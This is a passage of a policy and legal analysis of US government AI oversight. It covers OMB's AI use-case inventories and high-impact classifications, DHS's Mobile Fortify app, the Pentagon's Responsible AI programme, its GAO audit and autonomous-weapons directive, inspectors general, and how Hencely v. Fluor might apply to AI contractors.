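OMB's combined inventory for 2025 listed 3,611 AI uses, and agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reported that about 12% of uses, or roughly 430, were high-impact. Another 110 were on OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact, but agencies had decided they did not qualify. Agencies had retired about 9% of the total. OMB's form has no field for why a use was retired, so nobody can count how many were retired for safety reasons.

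About 16% of uses fell into the two older categories in 2024, while 12% were high-impact in 2025. This drop does not prove that agencies were evading the rules, because part of it came from NASA. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, mainly because it began to include research projects, and only one of those entries was high-impact. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be nearly 14%. The number of entries is also a rough measure, since agencies can merge similar ones, as the Department of Homeland Security did with its tools for spotting cyber threats (DHS, 2024).

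The differences between agencies are harder to explain. High-impact uses made up 59% of the inventory at Veterans Affairs, 36% at Justice and 23% at DHS. At Health and Human Services they made up less than 1% (two of nearly 450), according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* Neither was in full use.

One of that department's offices receives hundreds of reports a day about the safety of migrant children it has released from its care. In 2024 it listed an AI tool to recommend which reports staff should handle first, and classified it as affecting safety. A very similar entry in the 2025 inventory mentioned only extracting data from the reports and checking that they were complete. The department decided that the tool's output was not a principal basis for any decision. That conclusion is defensible if the tool no longer ranks reports, but a child could still be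 harmed if the tool misread an urgent report and staff relied on its summary.

DHS often used the same reasoning. According to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*, in January 2026 the department had 51 active high-impact uses and had decided that another 46 did not qualify, even though they were on OMB's list. One of the 46 was a tool from the software company Palantir that helps immigration officers find leads. DHS explained that the tool produced only standardised address data.

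In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, advised that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the evidence and the reasoning before adopting the result. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026) quotes OPM's chief information officer as saying that some agencies had been "overly cautious". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that a tool that summarises and recommends candidates will obviously influence who gets hired.

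OPM's position depends on how good the human review is. Michigan's unemployment agency had to reverse many fraud findings that staff had helped to make, and Patriot missile crews also failed to catch a computer's mistakes. Under M-25-21, a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it. The memo's phrase is also "a principal basis" rather than "the principal basis", so an AI score could be one of several principal bases for a decision.

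Friedler would rather ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process, which is easier to answer. That test would cover far more systems, including many harmless ones, and agencies might then treat the seven practices as paperwork.

### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify is a phone app for immigration agents. An agent photographs someone's face, fingerprints or identity documents, and the app returns possible matches from government records. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses the app, but another part of DHS, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), owns the matching models.

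ICE began using it on 20 May 2025, about seven weeks after OMB issued M-25-21, according to DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*. OMB presumes that biometric identification in law enforcement is high-impact, and ICE agreed with that classification. But in January 2026, eight months after the launch, ICE still described every safeguard as in progress, including the testing and impact assessment that are supposed to come before deployment. ICE also said it had not tested the models itself and referred readers to CBP's entry, which listed unfinished safeguards too. The organisations behind the Nimrod's safety case had similarly relied on one another.

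The April deadline passed without an update from DHS, and the app was still in use. A partial government shutdown had disrupted the department for more than 50 days, though DHS had known about the deadline for a year. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reported that DHS published a new inventory in late July and had generally filled in the entries on safeguards for its high-impact uses. Anex-Ries asked what had happened with those tools between April and July. If the safeguards were not in place by 3 April, DHS should have switched the tools off.

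Even a complete entry would do little to help someone the app misidentified. Agencies report to OMB whether they have tested a system but do not have to publish the results, so the public cannot learn from the form how often Mobile Fortify is wrong.

Other entries in the July inventory changed in ways that made DHS's systems harder to assess:

- ICE moved a licence-plate reader back to pilot status, although it had been in operation since September 2025, and deleted the information on its safeguards. Pilots are exempt from the practices.
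- CBP decided that an identity app for travellers was not high-impact after all. It gave no reason and erased the safeguards it had previously reported.
- ICE disclosed that a translation tool used in immigration interviews had been running since June 2025. The January inventory had described it as not yet deployed.

DHS also reclassified one airport screening tool as high-impact and retired three high-impact systems. One was ICE's "Hurricane Score", which had rated since 2019 how likely immigrants were to abscond while their cases were pending. Another screened job applications to ICE. The third helped the Coast Guard spot people in distress in the water. Retiring the Coast Guard system could make people less safe, depending on what the Coast Guard uses instead.

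### Who has a reason to enforce the rules

M-25-21 lets the agency decide whether the rule applies, so the agency can often still choose x, the amount spent on care. A binding rule is supposed to set x regardless of what the agency prefers. Labeling a system high-impact adds months of work for its manager, who is unlikely to face questions for not doing so.

The officials who might check compliance have mixed duties. Chief AI officers must both promote AI and oversee compliance, and a White House fact sheet called them "change agents and AI advocates", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. OMB has considerable power over agencies because it shapes their budgets, but it has also told them to take a "forward-leaning and pro-innovation approach", and its memorandum sets no penalty for missing the deadline. NASA had a similar conflict when its safety engineers depended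 on the shuttle programme for their funding.

The memorandum gives people who are harmed little help in court. A footnote says that it "does not create rights or obligations for the public", so someone wrongly matched by Mobile Fortify cannot sue over a test that ICE skipped. In a negligence case, a skipped mandatory step might help a plaintiff get past the discretionary function exception, but phrases such as "where practicable" and "when appropriate" weaken several of the duties.

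Agencies can also loosen their own policies. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that a new DHS directive in October 2026 gave the department's chief AI officer the power to waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on particular uses. OMB's rules still require a written risk assessment before a waiver, but they do not contain a list of banned uses.

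### What publication has achieved

The inventories have improved. In 2023, GAO concluded that most were incomplete or inaccurate. The next year, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that DHS did not verify whether it had described each use correctly. By February 2026, GAO had found that DHS's latest inventory contained the required information, as EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reported. That inventory listed every safeguard for Mobile Fortify as "in progress", so an inventory can be complete even when a system it describes breaks the rules.

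Publication also let reporters compare two versions of the same file, which is how they found the deleted safeguards and the backdated translation tool. Nobody outside the Australian government could have made such a comparison with Robodebt. Some agencies also stopped or withdrew systems around the deadline, and several kept correcting their entries. The Environmental Protection Agency revised its list four days after the deadline and again in May, according to EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026).

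It is less clear that publicity changes the behaviour of an agency willing to ignore criticism. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argued in October that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the minimal standards the Trump administration had set. Veterans Affairs, which already had a large medical staff accustomed to testing and review, reported far more progress on a longer list of systems. The memorandum seems to have worked best where an agency had its own reasons to be careful.

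### Systems outside the rules

M-25-21 does not cover AI in national security systems, a legal category that includes weapons, military command and intelligence systems. Intelligence agencies do not have to publish inventories or follow the seven practices for any of their AI. Basic research is mostly exempt. The rules also do not bind state governments, so they would not cover a state unemployment agency even if it replaced a system like MiDAS with machine learning.

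The legal definition of an agency leaves out government-owned laboratories run by contractors, including those that do nuclear weapons work. The Energy Department lists some of their AI anyway, such as a search tool at Los Alamos.

The Defense Department must apply the practices to high-impact AI outside national security systems, such as software that screens civilian job applicants. OMB expects it to publish any waivers, and M-25-21 requires it to publish each decision that a use on OMB's list is not high-impact. But the department does not have to publish an inventory of its AI uses, so if it left a hiring tool out of those disclosures, reporters would have no public list to check them against.

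## The Pentagon's Responsible AI programme and its auditors

The White House rules for high-impact AI do not cover weapons, military command or intelligence, so the Defense Department largely sets its own rules there. Responsible AI is its programme for making AI safe, lawful and trustworthy. In October 2026 GAO reported that the programme was short of staff and poorly coordinated while the department was trying to adopt AI much faster.

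### Five principles, six tenets and 64 tasks

In February 2020 the defense secretary adopted five ethical principles for the department's AI, which should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Staff remain responsible for what a system does and should try to limit unintended bias. They should also understand how the system works, test it for defined uses, and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways.

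The deputy secretary added six tenets, or priority areas, in May 2021. A 2022 plan divided them into 64 "lines of effort", such as developing tools and training staff. The Department of Defense gave each one a lead office, but recognised that many were complex and would need help from across the department.

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office writes the guidance and oversees the programme. The armed services, agencies and commands, which the department calls components, carry out most of its tasks and find their own staff to do so. One of the first tasks they finished was naming or hiring people to lead on Responsible AI.

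The department always meant the programme to speed up the use of AI, reasoning that troops will adopt a system sooner if they have good reason to trust it. That is plausible, but it gives the AI office two jobs that can conflict. Officials told GAO that the office's Responsible AI Division was supposed to build trust through rigorous testing and monitoring while also streamlining policy and regulatory barriers.

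The office also lost rank in August 2025, when the department moved it from the deputy secretary to the under secretary for research and engineering. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the office's predecessor, thought the force would take the move to mean "This isn't a priority", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*. Supporters saw it as a step towards a more uniform push for AI.

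### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth signed a new AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now also styles itself. Hegseth told senior officials that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". The strategy rewards speed in several ways:

- The department should be able to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. This is a primary criterion for choosing future models.
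- Seven flagship projects must show progress every month. One develops AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out an attack. Another gives the department's three million staff access to leading commercial models.
- The AI office measures how quickly the flagship projects deploy their systems. It also measures how much people use AI systems and how they affect missions, and those results will largely decide future funding.
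- Officials will review the budgets of military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI.

None of these measures counts errors or accidents, although a system that often fails should score badly on its missions. The strategy discourages managers from slowing a rollout as a precaution, because they may lose funding if they wait for another round of tests. Hegseth also listed testing and certification among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers".

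Replacing a model quickly can improve safety, since the newer one may make fewer mistakes. But a model that is better on average may be worse at a particular military task, and 30 days leaves little time to find out.

The strategy also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board", which can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. The board can't waive the law on operational testing of major weapons, but it appears able to waive most of the Responsible AI programme, which is department policy. Hegseth did not repeal the programme's principles or tenets, but told the AI office to bring all existing AI policy into line with the strategy. Under the heading of Responsible AI, the strategy covers only ideological bias in models and suppliers' limits on military use.

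The wording of the fiscal 2027 defence bill therefore matters, since a House committee draft covers both rapid deployment of AI models and policy on autonomous systems. If Congress only tells the department to revise its policy, the board could presumably waive the new version too, but it could not waive a specific test written into the law.

### Approval for autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 governs weapons that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The Department of Defense first issued it in 2012, and the current public text is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

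The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the latest revision. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Unless a weapon is exempt, senior officials must approve it twice:

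1. **Before formal development.** The reviewers are the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check, among other things, that the design keeps attacks within the time and area the commander intended, that there is a plan for realistic testing, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.
2. **Before fielding.** The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. The reviewers now check that the weapon has performed well in realistic tests, that operators have suitable training and controls, and that lawyers have reviewed it again.

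The deputy secretary can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need, but not the legal review.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review. One exemption covers systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks while an operator supervises and can intervene. A Patriot missile battery in automatic mode would probably qualify, although Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in that role in 2003. The directive's general rules on testing and training would still apply to the battery. The directive does not cover cyber weapons.

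The 2023 revision of the directive added a flowchart, a working group and the AI ethical principles, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons, according to Breaking Defense. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, required the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and review it every year. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending.

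The dispute over the revision is partly about what counts as a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that officials still think mainly of drones and munitions, while the important decisions are moving into software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and decides when to strike. It would extend the definition to any such software that can select and engage targets without a person, although the CSIS researchers want the United States to adopt autonomy faster. *Just Security* favours tighter definitions within the existing framework.

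Neither approach would necessarily cover software that only recommends targets. If a person approves each strike, the weapon is not autonomous under the directive and does not need senior review. This exemption makes sense when the person can check the recommendation properly, but Patriot operators in 2003 had about a minute to do so. A definition that included every tool that influences a strike would cover much ordinary military software, more than three senior officials could review carefully.

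NSPM-11 also rescinded the Biden administration's October 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and ordered new policy for AI in national security systems, according to Mondaq. A framework accompanying the 2024 memorandum had prohibited some uses of AI and required risk assessments for others. How much protection the new policy offers will depend on whether it keeps similar restrictions.

### GAO's review of the programme

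A Senate report on the fiscal 2025 defence bill asked GAO to examine how the department was carrying out Responsible AI. The audit ran from September 2024 to October 2026. GAO drew on the department's guidance and officials' accounts, and surveyed ten components about one AI use each: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, two intelligence agencies, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. Three of the projects involved weapons for target recognition or seeing through camouflage, according to a photo caption in Eisner (2026), *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

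The results below are listed beside the tenets they relate to and come from two accounts of the review, EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* and Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

| Tenet | Aim | Related finding |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Clear responsibility and oversight | All ten components had taken at least one step; nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to |
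| Warfighter trust | Training, testing and monitoring | Seven said outputs would be continuously monitored after deployment; three did not know |
| Product and acquisition lifecycle | Managing risk from design onwards | Six had identified operational risks; four had not |
| Requirements validation | Including Responsible AI in what a system must do | Four said no requirements for their system matched the tenets |
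| Responsible AI ecosystem | Cooperation with industry, universities and allies | The Air Force said suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency |
| Workforce | Enough people with the right skills | The central office had filled three of ten posts |

The components did best on governance, which they could address largely by writing guidance and setting up committees, and worse on questions about a particular system. In military procurement, a requirement is a formal statement of what a product must do, and suppliers design and test to it. If there is no requirement for an operator to be able to stop the system quickly, the supplier may not build that feature and testers may not look for it. The four systems without matching requirements could still have been safe, since engineers often take unwritten precautions, but a new supplier or manager would have no duty to keep them.

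The answers on risk are also worrying. Any AI system used in military operations can fail in some way, so an office that has identified no operational risks has probably not finished looking for them.

### A council that stopped meeting

The Responsible AI Working Council is supposed to bring the department's components together to solve shared problems, but it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including other AI safety efforts such as a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide project on AI risk.

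Four components told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems the council could have helped with. The Joint Staff struggled to coordinate tasks from the 2022 plan. The Air Force had trouble finding out what other components did when it was setting up its own oversight. The council still has no charter stating its responsibilities or how often it must meet, so GAO warned that it "is at risk of lapsing again".

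The staff shortage helps explain the gap. A 2023 memo authorised ten Responsible AI posts in the central office, including one for an AI ethicist. Only three had been filled by February 2026, as Oliverio (2026) also reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was restructuring. The department had meanwhile counted 378 AI uses, or 126 for each person in post. The components do most of the checking, so the three staff do not have to review every system, but they have little time to help a component that lacks expertise.

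By April 2026, 29 of the plan's 64 tasks were unfinished. That count does not measure how much safety work was missing, because naming an official and building a way to test models each count as one task. The Marine Corps also told GAO that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where some of the most dangerous uses are likely to be.

GAO recommended that the AI office issue a charter for the council and address the Responsible AI Division's need for staff. The department agreed with both recommendations in an email, but GAO's account gives no date for completing them. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out older recommendations on AI collaboration and the AI workforce.

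### The limits of ten cases

GAO cautioned that its ten cases do not represent the whole department. Even if it had picked them at random, four answers out of ten would be consistent with anything from about 12% to 74% of the department's AI uses. Because GAO did not pick them at random, that range understates the uncertainty. The total of 378 is also uncertain. In 2022 GAO found that the department's AI inventory left out classified activities, and in 2026 officials said the true number of uses was probably higher than their count.

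The components answered the survey between 12 June and 14 August 2025, about five months before Hegseth issued the new strategy. Their answers therefore show that there were gaps before the push for speed began, but not whether it made safeguards weaker. GAO's case summaries included later information, up to March 2026.

The survey also relied on what officials said about their own systems. The officials had some reason to make their offices look good, so their admissions that safeguards were missing are probably more reliable than their assurances that safeguards existed. The seven who promised continuous monitoring may not all deliver it.

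Finally, GAO examined procedures rather than accidents. No official inquiry appears to have published findings on whether AI contributed to a harmful American strike in 2026, so it remains unclear whether AI has caused such harm and whether following the tenets would have prevented it. The lack of published findings also weakens officials' personal incentive to be careful.

### Inspectors general

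The department also has its own auditor, the inspector general. The Inspector General Act of 1978 placed inspectors general inside major federal agencies to look for waste, fraud and mismanagement, and Congress added one for the Defense Department in 1982. The president nominates the inspector general, and the Senate confirms the nominee.

An inspector general has a legal right to the agency's records and can subpoena documents from contractors. The subpoena power is useful for AI because a supplier may refuse to give an ordinary customer its test results. Inspectors general cannot order an agency to change anything, so they depend on their reports to prompt changes.

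The inspector general reports twice a year to the head of the agency, who must send the report to Congress within 30 days. The head may add comments but may not rewrite it. If a problem is particularly serious, the inspector general can report it immediately, and the head then has seven days to tell Congress. An agency head therefore hears about problems early but has little chance of keeping them from Congress.

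In most agencies the head may not stop an inspector general's audit, but the defense secretary may stop one that needs information about sensitive operational plans, intelligence, counterintelligence, certain criminal investigations, or other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. The secretary may do so only if he or she considers it necessary to protect national security. The inspector general then has 30 days to inform the responsible committees of Congress, and the secretary has another 30 days to give them reasons.

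An audit of software that chooses targets would almost certainly need this kind of information. The secretary could therefore stop the audits that matter most for military AI, although the duty to explain would make that hard to do quietly. The safety board for nuclear weapons plants has a similar problem when the Energy Department withholds records.

The inspector general's published work on AI has dealt mainly with management. A 2020 audit found that the department needed better standards for governing AI, and that components and contractors did not consistently protect the data they used for it. In 2022 the inspector general published an evaluation of how the department managed contracts for Project Maven, which uses AI to find objects in images and video. Such work can reveal weak controls, but neither review was meant to measure how often a model mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military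 one. To measure that, auditors would need their own technical staff or access to someone else's tests. The test office is the most obvious source of those tests, but it has had far fewer staff since the 2025 cuts.

### The dismissals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including Robert Storch at the Defense Department. The president may remove an inspector general, but must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each removal. Trump gave no such notice, and the only reason given in the dismissal emails was "changing priorities".

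Storch and seven others sued. In September 2025 a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that the dismissals were illegal but refused to reinstate the eight. She reasoned that the president could give the proper notice and dismiss them again a month later. The notice rule gives Congress a chance to object to a dismissal but does not prevent it. GAO is less vulnerable because its head serves a 15-year term and cannot be dismissed by the president alone.

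Inspectors general who fear dismissal may avoid subjects that would anger the White House. That effect is hard to observe because nobody publishes a list of audits that were never started. The Defense Department's inspector general's office did continue to criticise the department's leadership. In December 2025, under an acting head, it published an evaluation concluding that Hegseth had broken department policy by sending details of a planned strike in Yemen from a personal phone on the messaging app Signal. Members of the Senate Armed Services Committee had asked for the inquiry after a magazine revealed the messages. The evaluation shows that the office could still investigate a public scandal, but it is weaker evidence that the office would look for an unknown fault in a secret AI system.

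### Whether audits change what agencies do

GAO can't give agencies orders, but it has generally reported that they carry out about three-quarters of its recommendations within four years. Agencies would have made some of these changes anyway, however, and auditors have a reason to recommend things that agencies are likely to accept. An auditor can also achieve a high rate largely through recommendations for new plans and guidance, which may do little to prevent accidents.

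The Defense Department has a mixed record of acting on GAO's AI recommendations. GAO lists at least one recommendation from its 2022 review as implemented. In May 2026, GAO's 2022 advice on collaboration was still open, more than four years after GAO gave it. GAO's December 2023 advice on the AI workforce was also still open, although the department had "generally agreed" at the time to set a timetable for defining and identifying its AI workers, according to FEDweek. The department's 2026 agreement to address staffing in the Responsible AI Division should therefore count for little until it hires people.

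An audit can have an effect before it is published. The Responsible AI council resumed meeting in August 2025, almost a year into GAO's audit and just as GAO was finishing its survey. Officials may have restarted the meetings because they knew auditors would ask about them. But the department also reorganised the AI office that month, so the timing is only weak evidence that the audit was the reason.

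Other agencies' experience suggests that auditors are better at getting missing information published than at changing who holds power. The Department of Homeland Security improved its AI inventory after GAO criticised it. But NASA let the shuttle programme keep funding its own safety checks for more than a decade after GAO objected, and changed the arrangement only after the Columbia disaster.

If that pattern holds, the council will probably get its charter, because a charter costs almost nothing and slows no project. Filling the seven empty posts is a better test, because it would take money and skilled people from an office that Hegseth has told to concentrate on speed, and part of the new staff's job would be to find reasons for delay.

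## Suing the supplier instead of the state: Hencely v. Fluor

Auditors can criticise a careless AI project, but they cannot make anyone compensate the people it harms. Immunity usually keeps those people from suing the government, but the government's suppliers have no immunity of their own. In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*, decided on 22 April 2026, six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices let an injured soldier sue a military contractor over its conduct in a war zone, because the government had neither ordered nor authorised that conduct. The case did not involve AI, but its reasoning applies equally to a company that runs AI for the armed forces.

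### The bombing at Bagram

On Veterans Day 2016, a Taliban operative named Ahmad Nayeb walked towards a five-kilometre race at Bagram Airfield, then the largest American base in Afghanistan. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old Army specialist, tried to question him, and Nayeb detonated a suicide vest. The explosion killed five people and wounded 17. It fractured Hencely's skull and left him permanently disabled. The Army concluded that Hencely had probably prevented a much worse attack.

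Fluor provided logistics at the base, and Nayeb worked for one of its subcontractors in the vehicle yard. The military's "Afghan First" policy required contractors to hire as many Afghans as possible. The military had screened and approved Nayeb, although it knew he had once been involved with the Taliban. Base rules required Fluor to escort workers like him everywhere except at their work sites and to keep them in constant view.

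The Army's investigation found Fluor primarily responsible. Fluor's supervisors did not clearly understand who was supposed to watch Nayeb. Fluor did not adequately discipline him for sleeping on the job or for leaving his work area without a reason. He checked out tools he did not need for his work and used them to build the bomb on the base. Fluor relied on a sign-out system run by another Afghan employee instead of escorting him to the exit after his shift. On the day of the attack, nobody noticed for nearly an hour that he was missing.

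Hencely could not sue the Army, so he sued Fluor for negligence under the law of South Carolina, where two of Fluor's subsidiaries are based. The trial court ruled for Fluor in 2021, and the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit agreed in 2024. The appeals court applied a doctrine called battlefield preemption. Under this doctrine, federal law overrode any state-law claim against a contractor that took part in wartime combat activities under military command, even if the contractor had disobeyed the military.

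### Helicopters, air conditioners and dikes

The Fourth Circuit based its rule on *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine pilot drowned after his helicopter crashed during training. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch should have opened inward. The government's contract required it to open outward, so the company could not have satisfied both the contract and the safety duty the father wanted the court to impose.

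The Supreme Court held that federal law blocks a claim over the design of equipment if three conditions are met:

1. The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the United States about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

Without the third condition, a supplier that knew about a danger would be safer if it kept quiet.

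The Court also said that a supplier would usually have no protection when it sells a stock model or when the contract leaves the design of the dangerous feature to the supplier. For example, if the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, the manufacturer can meet the contract and also add a safety feature that state law requires.

An older rule protects contractors who do what the government told them to. In *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction* (1940), a company built dikes on the Missouri River under military orders, and the work washed away part of a family's land. The Court held that a contractor is not liable for carrying out the government's will if the government had the power to authorise the work. A contractor that exceeds its authority is not protected.

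### The majority's reasoning

Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority in *Hencely*, began by noting that neither the Constitution nor a federal statute expressly barred the suit. The combatant activities exception protects the government, and the Federal Tort Claims Act does not cover contractors. Congress had shown that it could protect contractors when it wanted to, as it did for companies that carried out atomic weapons tests. It had also sent injury claims by contractors' own employees through an administrative process, but had not done so for soldiers hurt on military bases.

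*Boyle* did not help Fluor either, because the government had not told the company to do what Hencely complained of. The Army required Fluor to hire Afghans but, on Hencely's account, did not require it to leave Nayeb unsupervised or lend him tools he did not need. Thomas compared the contract to the air conditioner contract. A claim about combat would conflict with federal interests only if the conduct could reasonably count as the military's "own conduct or decision".

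Fluor and the federal government also argued that the Constitution's grant of war powers barred the suit. Thomas replied that courts had heard wartime claims since the country's early years. In 1804 the Supreme Court held a Navy captain liable for seizing a Danish ship, even though he had followed orders, because the orders exceeded the president's legal authority.

The Court did not decide whether Fluor was negligent. It assumed, as the Fourth Circuit had, that Fluor had departed from its instructions, and sent the case back. The government had supported Fluor's attempt to stop the suit even though the Army had blamed the company for the attack, so victims cannot rely on an agency to help them recover damages from a supplier that failed it.

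### The dissent's reasoning

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, thought the majority had started with the wrong question. Because the Constitution gives the power to wage war to the federal government alone, Alito argued, state law in that field must give way if it substantially interferes with federal decisions, even if no statute says so and a company could obey both state and federal law. In 1819, the Court had stopped Maryland from taxing a national bank without citing any law that forbade the tax. Alito considered *Boyle* irrelevant because it protected the government's interest in buying equipment, while this case concerned its interest in fighting a war.

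Alito wrote that the military had weighed the danger of hiring a former Taliban member against its hope of stabilising Afghanistan, and had accepted the risk. At trial, Fluor planned to blame the military, which would not be there to defend itself. Alito added that lawyers could demand sensitive documents and question commanders, and that jurors might end up judging the hiring policy. The court might even have to apply Afghan law, since South Carolina normally uses the law of the place where an injury happened.

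The threat of lawsuits could also lead contractors in combat to weigh an officer's instructions against what a jury might say years later. Alito added that under South Carolina law Fluor might have to pay all of Hencely's compensatory damages even if the military was partly at fault, because the military is immune from paying its share.

Thomas answered some of this by noting that the Fourth Circuit had concluded the claims did not require a court to evaluate military judgments, and that both sides had relied on South Carolina law. But Alito's practical concern is stronger for AI than it was at Bagram. Fluor's duty to escort Nayeb was easy to separate from the Army's decision to let him in. When an AI system fails, the cause may be the supplier's training data, the threshold an officer chose, or the way the two interacted, so a court would have trouble judging the company without judging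 the officer.

### Three invented AI supplies

No court appears to have applied these rules to an AI model yet, so predictions have to be based on the cases about helicopters, dikes and base security.

**A commercial model sold unchanged.** A military hospital licenses a model that summarises patients' records, the same version every other customer gets. The model omits a soldier's drug allergy, and a doctor prescribes the drug. The soldier cannot sue the hospital, but the supplier would probably have no defence under *Boyle*, because this is a stock product. The soldier would still have to prove negligence or a defect under state law. The supplier would argue that the doctor should have checked the record, and would cite any warning it gave customers to verify summaries. Its position would improve if the hospital had written instructions telling the model what to leave out, since the omission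 might then be the government's choice.

**A model built to detailed specifications.** The Army orders software for a driverless truck. It specifies that the truck must brake only when the model assigns at least a 90% probability to an obstacle, because false alarms would stop convoys under fire. The supplier warns in writing that the model often assigns a lower probability when the obstacle is a person lying down. The Army approves the design anyway, and a truck runs over a soldier during training. *Boyle* would probably bar the soldier's claim against the supplier. The soldier cannot sue the Army either, so neither organisation would have to pay damages, even though both knew about the danger.

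The outcome would be much less certain if the Army had specified only that the model must detect 99% of obstacles. Like the air conditioner's cooling capacity, that requirement sets a result and leaves the supplier to decide how to achieve it. This problem is common with machine-learning models because the government can specify the training data, the tests and the threshold, but nobody writes down the features the model learns to recognise. A court would have to decide whether approving the data, tests and threshold amounts to approving a flaw in what the model learned. After an update, the model in the truck might also no longer match the one the Army approved.

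The duty to warn also has a gap, because it covers only dangers the supplier knows about. A company that tests less therefore has less to disclose. A careless supplier could still lose on the first two conditions, but the third gives it no reason to look for more dangers.

**A model run against instructions.** At a base overseas, a contractor's staff use a model to watch camera feeds for intruders. The military has ordered that a person watch the feeds too. To save money, the staff rely on the model alone at night, and it misses an attacker who injures a soldier. This is close to *Hencely*, and the soldier's claim should survive.

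The outcome would be harder to predict if an officer had known about the night shifts and said nothing. The ruling protects claims over conduct the government did not authorise, but leaves unclear how explicit an authorisation has to be. A case would also be difficult if the staff followed every instruction but the model did something the military had forbidden, such as unlocking a gate. The soldier's lawyers would call that a failure of supervision, as at Bagram, while the company might call it a design problem and rely on *Boyle*.

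In the second and third examples, the evidence might also be secret. The government can withhold information if disclosing it would endanger national security, and a soldier might be unable to prove the case without the test results or the orders.

### How the cost can return to the agency

The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) says the ruling replaces a categorical bar with an inquiry into what the contractor did. Miller & Chevalier's *Supreme Court Further Exposes Military Contractors to State Tort Liability* concludes that the ruling weakens key defences. Five days after the decision, Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that defence contractors were poised to reconsider their pricing.

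Higher prices could make the agency more careful even though nobody can sue it. In the earlier example, a $2 million test cuts the chance of a $100 million accident from 5% to 1%. A supplier that expected to pay for the whole accident would add about $5 million to its price if the agency skipped the test, but only $1 million if the agency ran it. Testing would therefore save the agency $2 million after paying for the test. The agency would pay the higher price from its own budget, unlike a court award that the Judgment Fund pays.

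The real effect would be smaller, because many victims could not sue the supplier or would lose. The supplier also has to know whether the agency ran the test, and the agency needs a rival supplier or enough bargaining power to get the discount.

### How the exposure can disappear

An indemnity can remove both the supplier's incentive and the price signal, as it did for the companies that ran nuclear weapons plants. Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets the Defense Department and some other agencies promise to cover a contractor's losses from "unusually hazardous" risks when this would help national defence. The promise normally covers losses beyond the contractor's insurance. It excludes losses caused by wilful misconduct or bad faith among senior managers, but still covers those caused by ordinary carelessness among staff. A senior official must approve the indemnity, which applies only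 to risks defined in the contract. An AI weapon might qualify as unusually hazardous, but it would be much harder to argue that software for sorting invoices does.

The SAFETY Act of 2002 offers narrower protection, for anti-terrorism technology. If the Department of Homeland Security approves a product, the Act caps the supplier's liability for a terrorist attack at the amount of insurance the department requires it to carry. If the department also certifies the product, courts presume that the supplier has the government contractor defence unless the plaintiff shows fraud or wilful misconduct in the application. The Act could protect the supplier of a model that failed to spot a bomb at an airport, but not one whose model wrongly identified an innocent traveller as a suspect, because that claim would not arise from an attack. To get the protection, the supplier must submit its product for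 examination by the department and buy insurance, which brings some outside scrutiny that a simple indemnity would not.

Insurance for AI is becoming less reliable. Some American insurers now offer business policies that exclude harm from generative AI, and ordinary liability policies usually exclude war. A large technology company can pay for a serious accident itself, but an uninsured start-up may have too few assets, so the victim could win a judgment and never collect it.

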